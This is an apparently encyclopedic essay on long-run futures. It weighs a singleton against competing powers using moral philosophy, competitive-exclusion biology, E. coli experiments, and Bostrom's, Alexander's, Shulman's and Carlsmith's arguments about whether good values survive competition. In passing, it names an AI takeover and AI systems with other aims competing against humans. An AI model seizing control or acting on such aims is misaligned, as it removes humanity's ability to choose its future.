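# Competing civilizations or one lasting order: comparing the moral value of multipolar and singleton futures

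## The two kinds of future and what is being compared

Philosophers and economists who write about the very long-run future, over thousands or even billions of years, often classify possible futures by who holds power. In a singleton, one decision-making power stands above all others. In a multipolar future, several independent powers share the top level, as states do today. A singleton could end war, but it could also hold a civilization to bad aims permanently. In a multipolar future, the powers could check one another, though competition between them could gradually destroy much that people care about. Moral philosophy is the main field for judging which future would be worth more, but the comparison also draws on economics to assess the harm rivalry does and on evolutionary theory to explain what survives it.

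### One power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization lay within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart for either to affect the other.

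A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Some of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, those values, together with everyone who held them, would count as an agency in his broad sense. A moral code could also create a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could detect who did not, outsiders would lose by staying out and would join out of self-interest. If the code prescribed enough to coordinate action across the whole society, it would form a singleton without anyone founding a state. All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, in which each party, acting alone, does what leaves everyone worse off. Bostrom bases his case for wanting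 a singleton on this ability. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that for a singleton to exist, humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. It could contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A machine that governed it might control only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. It might even foster diversity deliberately. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy, though some would.

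The definition does not specify whether a singleton is good or how long it lasts. Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge, but a world republic that revised its aims every century would also fit his definition.

### Many powers, and what selection does to them

A multipolar future has several independent powers at the top level, whether they are at war or leave one another in peace. A competitive future is a multipolar future in which selection among the powers, rather than anyone's choice, determines what lasts. Selection here means much the same as it does in biology. Powers differ in their habits and aims, some of those differences help them grow or defend themselves, and over time the helpful traits become common whether or not anyone wanted them to.

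It can be hard to tell whether there is one power or several. Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers this definition and finds it unclear whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. A worldwide confederation of that type would be just as hard to classify.

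Assadi writes about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future is evolutionary if the world differs persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to choose. A chosen future can still include competition, such as firms competing for customers or politicians for votes, when somebody set up those contests for a purpose. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied also counts as chosen, provided it falls within the range that the parties would have accepted in bargaining.

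In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi clarifies two points. First, he asks what people would have chosen beforehand, because the inhabitants of almost any future will probably find it reasonable. If competition produced a population that loved work above all else, its contentment would not show that people beforehand would have chosen that future. Second, he grants that a process nobody chose might, by coincidence, lead to a future people would have wanted, and says that his main concern is whether choice is possible at all. That fits a little awkwardly with the wording of his definition, which depends on what people would have chosen. The difference matters when comparing value, since a future that nobody was able to choose could still be very good. Assadi says as much in the paper, where he declines to define an evolutionary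 future in moral terms.

His historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When those populations grew and came into conflict with foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone in the world was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people could not coordinate across the globe, and a band that refused to farm would only have lost its land to one that did.

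Assadi claims only that this reading is plausible. He cites genetic evidence that farming spread through Europe because farming peoples moved, which fits displacement better than foragers copying the idea, and anthropological work on the decline in health. Neither kind of evidence shows what anyone would have preferred, and as he remarks in the interview, no memoirs survive from people who farmed against their will. Even if most foragers would have voted against agriculture, that would not show that it made the world worse. Farming made each life harder, at least for a long time, but it also made room for far more lives and for the cities and writing that came later. Whether the change was good overall depends on how one weighs these effects.

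### Number and change are separate questions

How many powers a future has is a separate question from whether their values can change. People usually picture a singleton as one power with unchanging values and competition as many powers whose values shift, but other combinations are possible, such as a single power whose values change.

Value lock-in is a state in which the values that steer a civilization can no longer change, or can change only negligibly. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it in nearly the same way, for the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), powerful actors might end up with many different values before the moment of lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set. This description applies whether there is one powerful actor or many. Jess Riedel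 had earlier described values as locked in when a singleton run by advanced AI holds them and they do not change over time, according to *what is lock in*, a survey of definitions by the research group Formation Research. That describes one case well, but as a general definition it would hide the possibility that many powers could be just as rigid.

The number of powers can become permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of independent groups that send waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently impossible. Such a civilization could never again form a singleton, but each group's values might keep changing.

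Taking the two questions separately gives four combinations.

| | Values can no longer change | Values can still change |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | Locked singleton: a world order whose aims no later ruler or citizen can amend | Reflecting singleton: a world order that lasts, while its inhabitants go on revising its aims |
| **Several powers** | Many powers with fixed values: each hands on its aims intact, and none crowds out the rest | Many powers under selection: aims vary, and those that help their holders to compete become common |

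A reflecting singleton could be able to defeat every threat and still be open to reform, because an institution can be stable against some kinds of change and not others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution whose values depend only on the decisions of certain people. If those people were the whole population, the institution could be safe from conquest and accident, but its values could still change if the population decided to change them.

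In a multipolar future, much depends on how well each power can pass on its aims. Suppose every power designs its own successors, who design theirs in turn. If each handover is perfect, the original values can keep shaping everything that follows. If handovers are imperfect, variants appear, and because some spread faster than others, selection can act on them.

Besides perfect handovers, the fixed multipolar case requires the powers to be about equally good at holding what they have, whatever their aims. Otherwise, two powers might keep their aims unaltered for a million years while one of them, because its aims favour expansion, grew from a tenth of all resources to nearly the whole. The values steering the civilization would then have changed even though neither power's values had. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include this condition when they suggest that the world's values might settle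 down by default, without any singleton. Their other conditions are that technology has matured, so that new inventions no longer cause disruption; that people have stopped dying, so that one generation no longer replaces another; and that people can cheaply and reliably give any goal to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They judge this combination of conditions "not very unlikely."

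The remaining cell is labelled for the case that worries people, but it covers more than that. Values among many powers can also change because people argue, learn and persuade one another, and a multipolar world where that was the main source of change would not be a competitive future as defined above. Selection can also stop changing values. Assadi suggests that if technology stops advancing, whichever practices are then the most competitive may stay dominant indefinitely, so that a competitive future ends in something close to lock-in that nobody intended.

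Most of the debate compares the locked singleton with many powers under selection. These differ both in the number of powers and in whether values are fixed, so a preference between them does not tell us which difference matters. The other two cases, a reflecting singleton and many powers with fixed values, let us vary one feature at a time. The objection that a locked singleton could never correct a moral error is an objection to fixed values. It applies equally to many powers with fixed values, but not to a reflecting singleton. The objection that a single failure would ruin everything is about there being only one power, and reflection would only partly answer it. This method is limited because the two features may interact. Fixed values might be tolerable if a thousand powers held a thousand different sets of them, but disastrous if one power held one set. In that case, the harm would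 come from the combination and not from either feature alone.

### The value of a future, and expected value

The value of a future is how good it is as a whole, counting everything that matters morally from now until its end. On the simplest approach, this depends on how many lives the future contains and how well they go. Assadi uses these two quantities to explain why possible futures could differ so much in value, because the population could be any size up to the enormous maximum the universe could support, and the quality of lives could also vary widely. Other views count further things, such as knowledge, beauty or justice. A future can also have negative value, if it contains more bad than good. The value of a future is separate from its probability and from what it would take to bring it about. For example, having to fight a war to found a world state would be a reason not to try,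 but the war would not make the state worse to live in afterwards.

Singleton and competitive futures can each be good or bad, so comparing the two kinds requires averaging over the possible futures in each. The standard way is to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a locked singleton has a 10 per cent chance of being superb, worth 100, and a 90 per cent chance of being mediocre, worth 5, so its expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. A competitive future certain to be worth 12 would have a lower expected value, even though it would turn out better nine times in ten. If the chance of the superb outcome were 5 per cent, the singleton's expected value would fall to 9.75, which reverses the ranking. If that chance stayed at 10 per cent but the likely outcome were a tyranny worth −20, the singleton's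 expected value would be −8. Small changes in beliefs about the possible futures of each kind can therefore decide the comparison, and nobody has good evidence for such numbers.

When values settle also affects how widely the possible outcomes vary. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a personal judgement that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists possible causes, ranging from AGI-enforced institutions to the first immortal beings.

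People who rank the two futures compare a few features: how much variety a future would hold, which values would survive in it, how much of its resources rivalry would waste, whether it would stagnate, whether it would stay open to kinds of good that nobody has yet thought of, and how free its inhabitants would be. Some of these may matter only because they affect people's lives, while others may have final value, meaning value for their own sake. Ethical theories disagree about which are which and how much each should count, and someone unsure which theory is right has to account for that uncertainty when ranking the futures.

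## Does competition preserve variety or remove it?

Whether a multipolar future keeps its variety depends on selection. Evolutionary biology shows that small advantages can compound until one type has replaced all the others, but also that types can coexist for a very long time if each does better when it is rare.

### How a small advantage removes its rivals

Biologists call the first result the competitive exclusion principle. Hardin (1960) summarized it in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." Suppose two populations do not interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, meaning they use the same resources in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin added that no two rates of multiplication in the real world are exactly equal, so one population always multiplies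 faster. The principle is often named after Georgii Gause, who tested it in the 1930s by growing species of microbes together. Hardin thought this undeserved, because Gause drew no general conclusion from his experiments and credited the idea to the earlier mathematics of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra.

A growth advantage compounds like interest. If a type makes up 1 per cent of a population and grows 1 per cent faster per generation than the rest, the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the type to reach 99 per cent of the population, the ratio has to rise to 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times its starting value. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.01, or about 920, generations, which would be about 23,000 years with human generations of 25 years.

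Hardin's own example was a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent a year and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank removes one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to their balance. If they start with equal balances, the one with the higher rate has 99 per cent of the money after about 47,000 years, which is a short time compared with the billions of years a civilization might last.

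Hardin conceded that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. If two similar species keep living together, a believer will conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. The principle also doesn't predict which species will survive. Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade, and one species always died out, but it wasn't always the same one.

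Hardin saw the same process in economics, where he thought unrestrained competition would end in monopoly unless firms made different products or the law intervened. But reducing the number of types is different from reducing the number of powers, and the difference matters when comparing futures. If a thousand independent powers all copied the same successful way of life, the future would still be multipolar but would have little variety.

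### Alexander's argument about values

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, applied similar reasoning to the things people care about. He named competition that nobody controls after Moloch, a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. When several parties compete for some goal, one of them finds that it can do better by giving up something else it values, such as leisure or honesty. The others must then make the same sacrifice or fall behind. Eventually they are all about equally competitive again, but nobody has the thing they gave up. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of notes on the essay, lists arms races, educational credentials and government corruption among the examples.

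Alexander accepts that this process has not yet finished. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination have held it back, but he expects technology to weaken these restraints. An authoritarian state might try to opt out, though he thinks it would probably lose to foreign rivals that had not opted out. He hopes for what he calls a Gardener, a power devoted to human values and strong enough to end the competition. In this report's terms, that would be a singleton with good aims.

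Alexander's claim goes further than Hardin's. Competitive exclusion removes the type that is worse at a shared way of life, whereas Alexander's process removes a feature from every type at once. At the extreme, it would leave a population with locust values, caring only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. But the argument works only for values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage. Competition will not remove honesty, for example, if honest traders attract more customers.

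### What lets many types coexist

Many species escape exclusion because they occupy different niches, as when birds that share an island eat different seeds. Simha (2022) explains that, on the older theory, the number of species that persist should match the number of distinct resources. The ecologist David Tilman developed this into what he called the R* rule, under which the species that can survive on the least of a shared resource outcompetes the others. The best competitor for nitrogen may be a poor competitor for light, so two resources can support two species.

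The limit on the number of species is less strict than this suggests. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a mathematical model in which any number of species can coexist on just four resources. They showed that earlier attempts to prove the limit had all assumed that growth rates increase linearly with the supply of resources.

Every organism has limited resources to divide among its traits, which helps explain why one species doesn't take every niche. A plant that puts more energy into deep roots has less for leaves, and an animal that grows armour gives up some speed. These trade-offs prevent any one design from being best at everything and winning everywhere.

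A type's success can also depend on how common it is. A parasite that specialises in the most abundant host does badly once that host becomes scarce, which lets the host recover. Biologists use the term negative frequency-dependent selection for cases where a type's advantage shrinks as it spreads. Ecologists' standard test for lasting coexistence, associated with Peter Chesson, is whether each type can increase when it is rare and the others are at their usual numbers.

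The earlier example comes out differently under this kind of selection. Suppose the new type again starts at 1 per cent of the population with an advantage of about 1 per cent, but the advantage falls steadily as the type spreads and reaches zero when it makes up 60 per cent. If p is its share of the population, its advantage is

s(p) = 0.01 × (1 − p/0.6).

The new type grows half a per cent faster than the old one when its share is 30 per cent, and half a per cent slower when its share is 90 per cent. It takes about 730 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 460 under a constant advantage, and then levels off at 60 per cent. If an accident pushed its share up to 90 per cent, it would fall back towards 60 per cent. Both types pass Chesson's test because each has the advantage when it is rare.

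If a type's advantage shrinks as the type spreads but never reaches zero, it still replaces the old type, only more slowly. If the advantage fell from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent along the way, the new type would take about 2,100 generations instead of 920 to grow from 1 to 99 per cent of the population.

### Two experiments with bacteria

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* could coexist. One strain produced a toxin, one was sensitive to it, and one was resistant. Each could beat one of the others, as in rock–paper–scissors. The producers killed sensitive cells. Sensitive cells outgrew resistant ones because the mutations that give resistance also hinder feeding. Resistant cells outgrew the producers because making the toxin slowed the producers' growth. In liquid, the resistant strain grew 1.91 times as fast as the producers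 but only 0.59 times as fast as the sensitive strain.

The team grew the three strains together in shaken flasks, where any cell could meet any other, and on plates, where each cell interacted mainly with its neighbours. Every 24 hours they moved a sample to fresh medium. For the plates, they pressed the colonies onto velvet and then pressed a clean plate onto the velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches. On another set of plates, they scrambled the pattern by pressing each plate down four times at different angles.

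After a week, or about 66 generations, all three strains were still abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, both the producers and the sensitive strain were too rare to detect. Since the scrambled plates gave the same result as the flasks, the mixing must have destroyed the variety, rather than the liquid doing so. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial ecology, describes toxin-producing *E. coli* as one of the best-studied examples of this effect. However, the team stopped after only a week because many sensitive cells had mutated into resistant ones, which broke the assumptions of the test.

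A computer model suggests that variety survives only when mixing is limited. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, simulated three such species on a grid where individuals could move. At low mobility, all three survived and chased one another in rotating spirals. Above a sharp threshold, two died out, and chance alone determined which one remained. With equal rates of killing and reproduction, the threshold came when an individual could explore about 0.045 per cent of the grid in one unit of time. The outcome depends on movement relative to the size of the territory, so variety is harder to maintain in a small world or in one where travel is fast.

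The other experiment has run far longer. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli*. As he describes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, 1 per cent of each population goes into a flask of fresh medium each day, and the cells grow until they have used up the glucose, which takes between six and seven generations. The flasks are well mixed and contain one main food, so the conditions look close to ideal for competitive exclusion.

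Yet in one of the populations, two types had emerged by generation 6,500 and have coexisted ever since, according to *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment*. Biologists call them L and S because they form large and small colonies. Both kept evolving for more than 14,000 generations without any newcomer replacing the pair, which *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* attributes to interactions between trade-offs. Similarly, *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* describes separate lineages that coexisted for over 10,000 generations in some of Lenski's populations.

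Researchers tried Chesson's test directly on another of his populations, in which some cells had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a second substance in the medium, and a lineage without this ability lived alongside them. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, they added a small number of the cells that could not use citrate to cultures of cells that could. The rare type multiplied about a thousandfold in a week, to roughly 4 million cells per millilitre. When they added it at about 30 million per millilitre, it fell to the same level, as expected with a mixed equilibrium. Its ability to recover when rare made extinction unlikely, but the lineage had died out in the original population some time after generation 43,500. When the researchers restarted 20 populations from a frozen sample of that generation, the lineage survived for 500 generations in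 all of them.

Coexistence of this kind is probably much less common than shrinking advantages. In the preprint *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested five mutations that had spread early in Lenski's populations, singly and in pairs, at starting shares from 1 to 99 per cent. The advantage shrank as the type spread in about three quarters of the contests, but they report only "at least two" contests, out of 35, in which it became a disadvantage. Part of their explanation for the shrinking is that a fast-growing majority uses up the glucose sooner, leaving it less time to build on its lead. This can slow a takeover, as in the 2,100-generation example above, but cannot reverse it.

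### Millidge's defence of competition

In a December 2025 talk in San Diego about a future in which vast numbers of AI systems compete, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used plankton as evidence against Alexander. Plankton are enormously diverse, he argued, even though they compete ferociously in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If such competition made everything alike, one "uber-plankton" should have displaced all the others. He attributed the diversity to finite energy budgets, diminishing returns to any one strength, the new niches that each species creates for others, and frequency dependence. He compared the last of these to coalition politics, in which the other parties turn against one that becomes too strong.

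Millidge also thinks that many human values, like humans themselves, came out of hard competition. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight alone, so affection and friendship gave people an advantage. Curiosity helped them explore, and anger moved them to punish cheats. Ideals such as justice and duty came later, as ways of teaching each generation to cooperate. On this account, competition produced kindness, and kindness can survive even where competition is strong.

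Millidge therefore disagrees with Alexander about spare resources. Alexander counts them among the things that protect values, while Millidge thinks they mostly allow random drift, and that most drift leads to nothing anyone would want. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, offers some support for the idea that abundance and cooperation go together. A forager with more food than she needs loses little by sharing, and if her partner survives to return the favour, both outlast those who don't share. But his evidence is mixed. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum of money, people rejected unfair offers less often as the sum grew, but proposers also offered a smaller share.

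Millidge gives six conditions under which competition produces cooperative values, and he discusses how the arrival of advanced AI might change them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any single member | One agent becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from dealing with others | Both sides profit from trade | Agents with one narrow aim each have little to trade |
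| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to restrain cheats | Agents that can read one another's minds may make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Agents who will meet again have a reason to keep faith | Longer memories and lives would strengthen it |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate and form alliances | Direct transfer of thoughts would strengthen it |
| Limited computing power | A rule such as "do not steal" costs less than calculating each case | Agents may work out exactly when betrayal pays |

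Cooperation could survive some of these changes even if the values did not. For example, agents that could never deceive one another might cooperate perfectly without needing honesty as a virtue, which Millidge thinks might even be an improvement.

It is also hard to judge competition fairly by the values it gave us, because beings shaped by competition will tend to approve of the result, as Assadi pointed out. Kindness spread where it helped people survive, so we can't assume it would last once it stopped helping. Millidge expects societies of AIs to arrive at many of the same values as humans, much as unrelated animals have evolved similar bodies. This suggests that competition could produce good values, but it gives us little reason to expect many different ones.

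### Many strategies, few aims

A strategy is a way of getting and holding resources, while an ultimate aim is what someone wants those resources for. Biology is good evidence about strategies but not about ultimate aims, as Millidge partly concedes when he remarks that plankton presumably have no values. Reichenbach and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 grams of soil from a Norwegian forest contain about 20,000 common species of bacteria. Each species has its own way of leaving descendants. If leaving descendants were also what they all wanted, the soil would contain 20,000 strategies but only one ultimate aim.

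Competition might also eliminate nearly every strategy but one and still leave a great variety of aims. For example, a hundred powers, each with a different aim, might all settle new territory as fast as they could and put off everything else until later, when one would devote its resources to music and another to mathematics. Selection could not favour one aim over another as long as the aims made no difference to how fast the powers grew. If variety of aims is good for its own sake, the distinction between strategies and aims matters a great deal.

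Frequency dependence protects an aim only if holding that aim gives access to a niche. A power that values scholarship above everything might live by trading its discoveries. If scholars became rare, the price of discoveries would rise and the power would recover. But a rival that cared nothing for knowledge might do research equally well for the money. The niche would then preserve research as an occupation without protecting those who love it. The scholars would be safe only if their love of the subject made them better at research.

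### Whether the niches would last

New inventions create new ways to make a living, but a civilization that had discovered everything useful would get no more niches from invention. In 1960, Hardin already doubted that economies could escape competitive exclusion forever by multiplying niches. Easy copying could remove other niches. A species can't choose to adopt another's design, but a technologically mature power might easily adopt any rival's. Each machine or organism would still face trade-offs, so every power would need many kinds, but all the powers might have the same collection.

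Merging could go further and reduce the number of powers. Millidge suggests that ancient Egypt did not grow into a world empire largely because its generals and officials had interests of their own. A ruler who could send out exact copies of itself would not have this problem. He compares the possible result to the evolution of single cells into animals, which have many specialised cells but act as one. He thinks it very possible that such a process would end in a singleton, and that the change would be irreversible. The singleton's aims would at least have some breadth, since a mind that grew by persuading others to join it would have to offer them something they valued.

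Distance could help preserve variety. Even at the speed of light, a message takes years to reach the nearest stars, so distant settlements would have to act on their own and might diverge. By the measure in Reichenbach's model, a civilization spread across many galaxies would be poorly mixed however fast its ships were, while one on a single planet could resemble Kerr's shaken flask. But in both the model and the experiment, every type had a rival that could beat it. A type that had the advantage everywhere would still spread from region to region, only more slowly.

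## Can beings who value more than growth survive competition?

Selection favours one aim over another only when the aims affect how fast their holders grow. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that beings who care about anything besides growth might be outcompeted and die out, and that only a singleton could prevent this. Others have replied that patient beings could grow as fast as anyone and enjoy the results afterwards. If Bostrom is right, a multipolar future could lose most of its value even if every power in it started out with good aims.

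### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom divides future beings into two kinds. Eudaemonic agents, named after the Greek word for flourishing, are conscious and spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as humour, friendship, sport and art. Fitness-maximizers spend all their resources on surviving and multiplying.

He describes two ways fitness-maximizers might take over. In one, people copy their minds into computers and then find it cheaper to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. Anyone who insists on doing these things personally, like a hobbyist growing vegetables, loses ground to more efficient rivals. The process might end in a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, unrelenting work.

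Bostrom's first premise is that the things people value may stop being useful. Love and play helped our ancestors leave descendants, but conditions have changed. People today are far from maximizing their offspring, since hardly anyone donates to sperm or egg banks as often as possible. He takes this as a sign that evolution has not yet adapted us to modern life.

The second premise is that spare resources will disappear. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploaded minds could double their numbers in days, but even a civilization spreading in every direction at the speed of light could not gain resources exponentially. Without limits on copying, average income would therefore fall close to subsistence. A mind that then spent a tenth of its income on music could afford fewer copies of itself than one that spent nothing on music.

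Music might survive as a display of quality, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays serve to attract mates, and future minds may reproduce without them. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might provide the same information with fewer resources. And some extravagant displays have no value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, where rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

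Eudaemonic agents could lose the competition without dying out. They might keep everything they started with while their share of total resources shrank towards zero. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because most resources would go to beings who did nothing worthwhile with them.

His remaining premises rule out milder remedies. Nobody could stop fitness-maximizers from arising, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply, and learning can change a mind's aims even when copying is perfect. A free market would not protect eudaemonic agents either. Property rights might break down, values might drift, and people who wanted flourishing beings in the distant future would each leave the others to pay for them. A single country could tax fitness-maximizers and subsidise everyone else, but this would make it less productive, and selection between countries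 would then work against it. Only a power without outside rivals could keep up such a policy indefinitely.

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional, and he states at the outset that he is not predicting this outcome. He sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads there by default. He wants to undermine the confident belief that evolution leads somewhere good. He argues that past progress is weak evidence for that belief, because even if life had died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any observers would find themselves on one where it had survived.

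He also grants that eudaemonic agents might survive an all-out war by joining the winning side. If that side's members could bind themselves permanently to one another, they would be safe from then on. But their alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, reached through a destructive war. He warns that creating a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

### Expanding first and flourishing later

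Bostrom assumes that beings who care about flourishing spend resources on it as they go, but they could save those resources instead. This idea underlies the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that beings with any values can copy the most competitive strategy and so keep their share of resources. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied it to competition between humans and AI systems with other aims. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

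The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it and the children benefit. By the same reasoning, Bostrom's outsourcing might do no harm if the person who hired the modules stayed conscious and decided how to use the profits.

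In 2012, Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin expanding into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could compete almost as well as the Locusts by expanding at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then creating the lives they wanted.

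Shulman first considered how much weight the Eudaimonians' values would add to their probes. Both civilizations would send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs software to run the whole enterprise, star maps and a library of technology, which together might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to eventually create good lives might add a billionth to that. Since data storage might be a tiny part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make more difference.

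The second step is about copying errors. Living things mutate, so the Eudaimonians' settlers might evolve into locusts along the way. Machines can compare several copies of their instructions and use error-correcting codes, which makes meaningful changes many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

Finally, the race for territory has an end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If unclaimed territory went on forever, even the slightest penalty would eventually be decisive. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the farthest a ship can ever travel is a fixed maximum distance multiplied by its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. A tiny difference in speed therefore has limited room to grow into a large difference in territory.

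The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Shulman's argument, agreed that the strategy could work for a power that controlled a large part of the early frontier and was patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else before using anything, but said this would take great foresight and self-control. Another commenter answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

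That reply helps once the probes have left, but somebody must first choose their program, and the choice has to hold for billions of years. Shulman's Eudaimonians are therefore closer to a power with fixed values than to one that keeps revising its aims. If they let their settlers reconsider, the settlers' values could diverge and selection could act on the differences. Strategy stealing may thus protect good values in a multipolar future by sacrificing some of the openness that people hope to find there.

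### Why nobody can bargain with locusts

Carlsmith thinks strategy stealing works best against rivals who want resources for some further purpose. His example is a being that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it and a benevolent power burned up galaxies in a race to claim them, both would have less to use, so both have a reason to agree to slow down. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help rivals make such agreements.

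Locusts have no reason to agree to slow down, because that would defeat their only aim. If burning a galaxy let them travel to the next one 1 per cent faster, they would burn it, while a power that wanted to use the galaxy might not. They would also welcome an arms race for its own sake. Carlsmith compares showing restraint towards them to cooperating with a leopard. He objects that Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not adequately distinguish contests that all sides would like to end from contests that one side wants to continue.

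He admits that locusts are a slightly unfair choice of opponent. We would expect some possible set of values to have an advantage over our own, but competition might never produce those values. He also thinks selection could produce locusts gradually, because anyone who shifts from valuing power only as a means to valuing it for its own sake may gain a small edge.

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* distinguishes selection within a civilization from selection between civilizations. Unless values lock in early, Buhler expects selection within a civilization to matter much more, because it has more room to operate.

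### Speed, defence and faithful copying

A small difference in speed matters more when rivals start closer together. Suppose two powers 10 light-years apart set out at the same moment, both at nearly the speed of light, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one is slower by a fraction ε, it falls ε × r light-years behind over a journey of r light-years. In the direction directly away from its rival, the slower power starts 10 light-years ahead, but it loses that lead when r = 10/ε. Beyond that distance, the faster power arrives first in every direction.

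| How much slower | Slower power's share of territory within 10 billion light-years |
|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | Just under a half |
| 1 part in 10 billion | About 46 per cent |
| 1 part in a billion | About an eighth |
| 1 part in 100 million | About 0.01 per cent |
| 1 part in 100 | Almost nothing: a region 1,000 light-years across |

If the penalty were Shulman's trillionth, the Eudaimonians would lose almost nothing, while Carlsmith's 1 per cent would confine them to a small part of one galaxy. Neither figure is a measurement. The penalty matters less when the two powers start farther apart. If they started a billion light-years apart, the slower one could be 1 per cent slower and still claim nearly half. This fits Buhler's view that selection is harsher within a civilization, whose members start close together.

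The penalty arises only if locusts burn resources for extra speed and others refuse to. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for a noticeable gain in speed early on, when reaching more galaxies would make up for the resources lost. They would burn less as the universe filled up, and by then the locusts would have little distance left in which to pull ahead.

Physics may narrow the gap further. Nothing travels faster than light, and raising a ship from 99 to 99.9 per cent of that speed takes about three and a half times as much energy. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) uses a model in which travel between galaxies takes so long that a civilization's frontier moves at almost the speed of its ships, and assumes that all ambitious civilizations reach a similar top speed. Similar speeds may be close enough for civilizations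 that start far apart, but neighbours might have to match each other's speed to better than one part in a billion.

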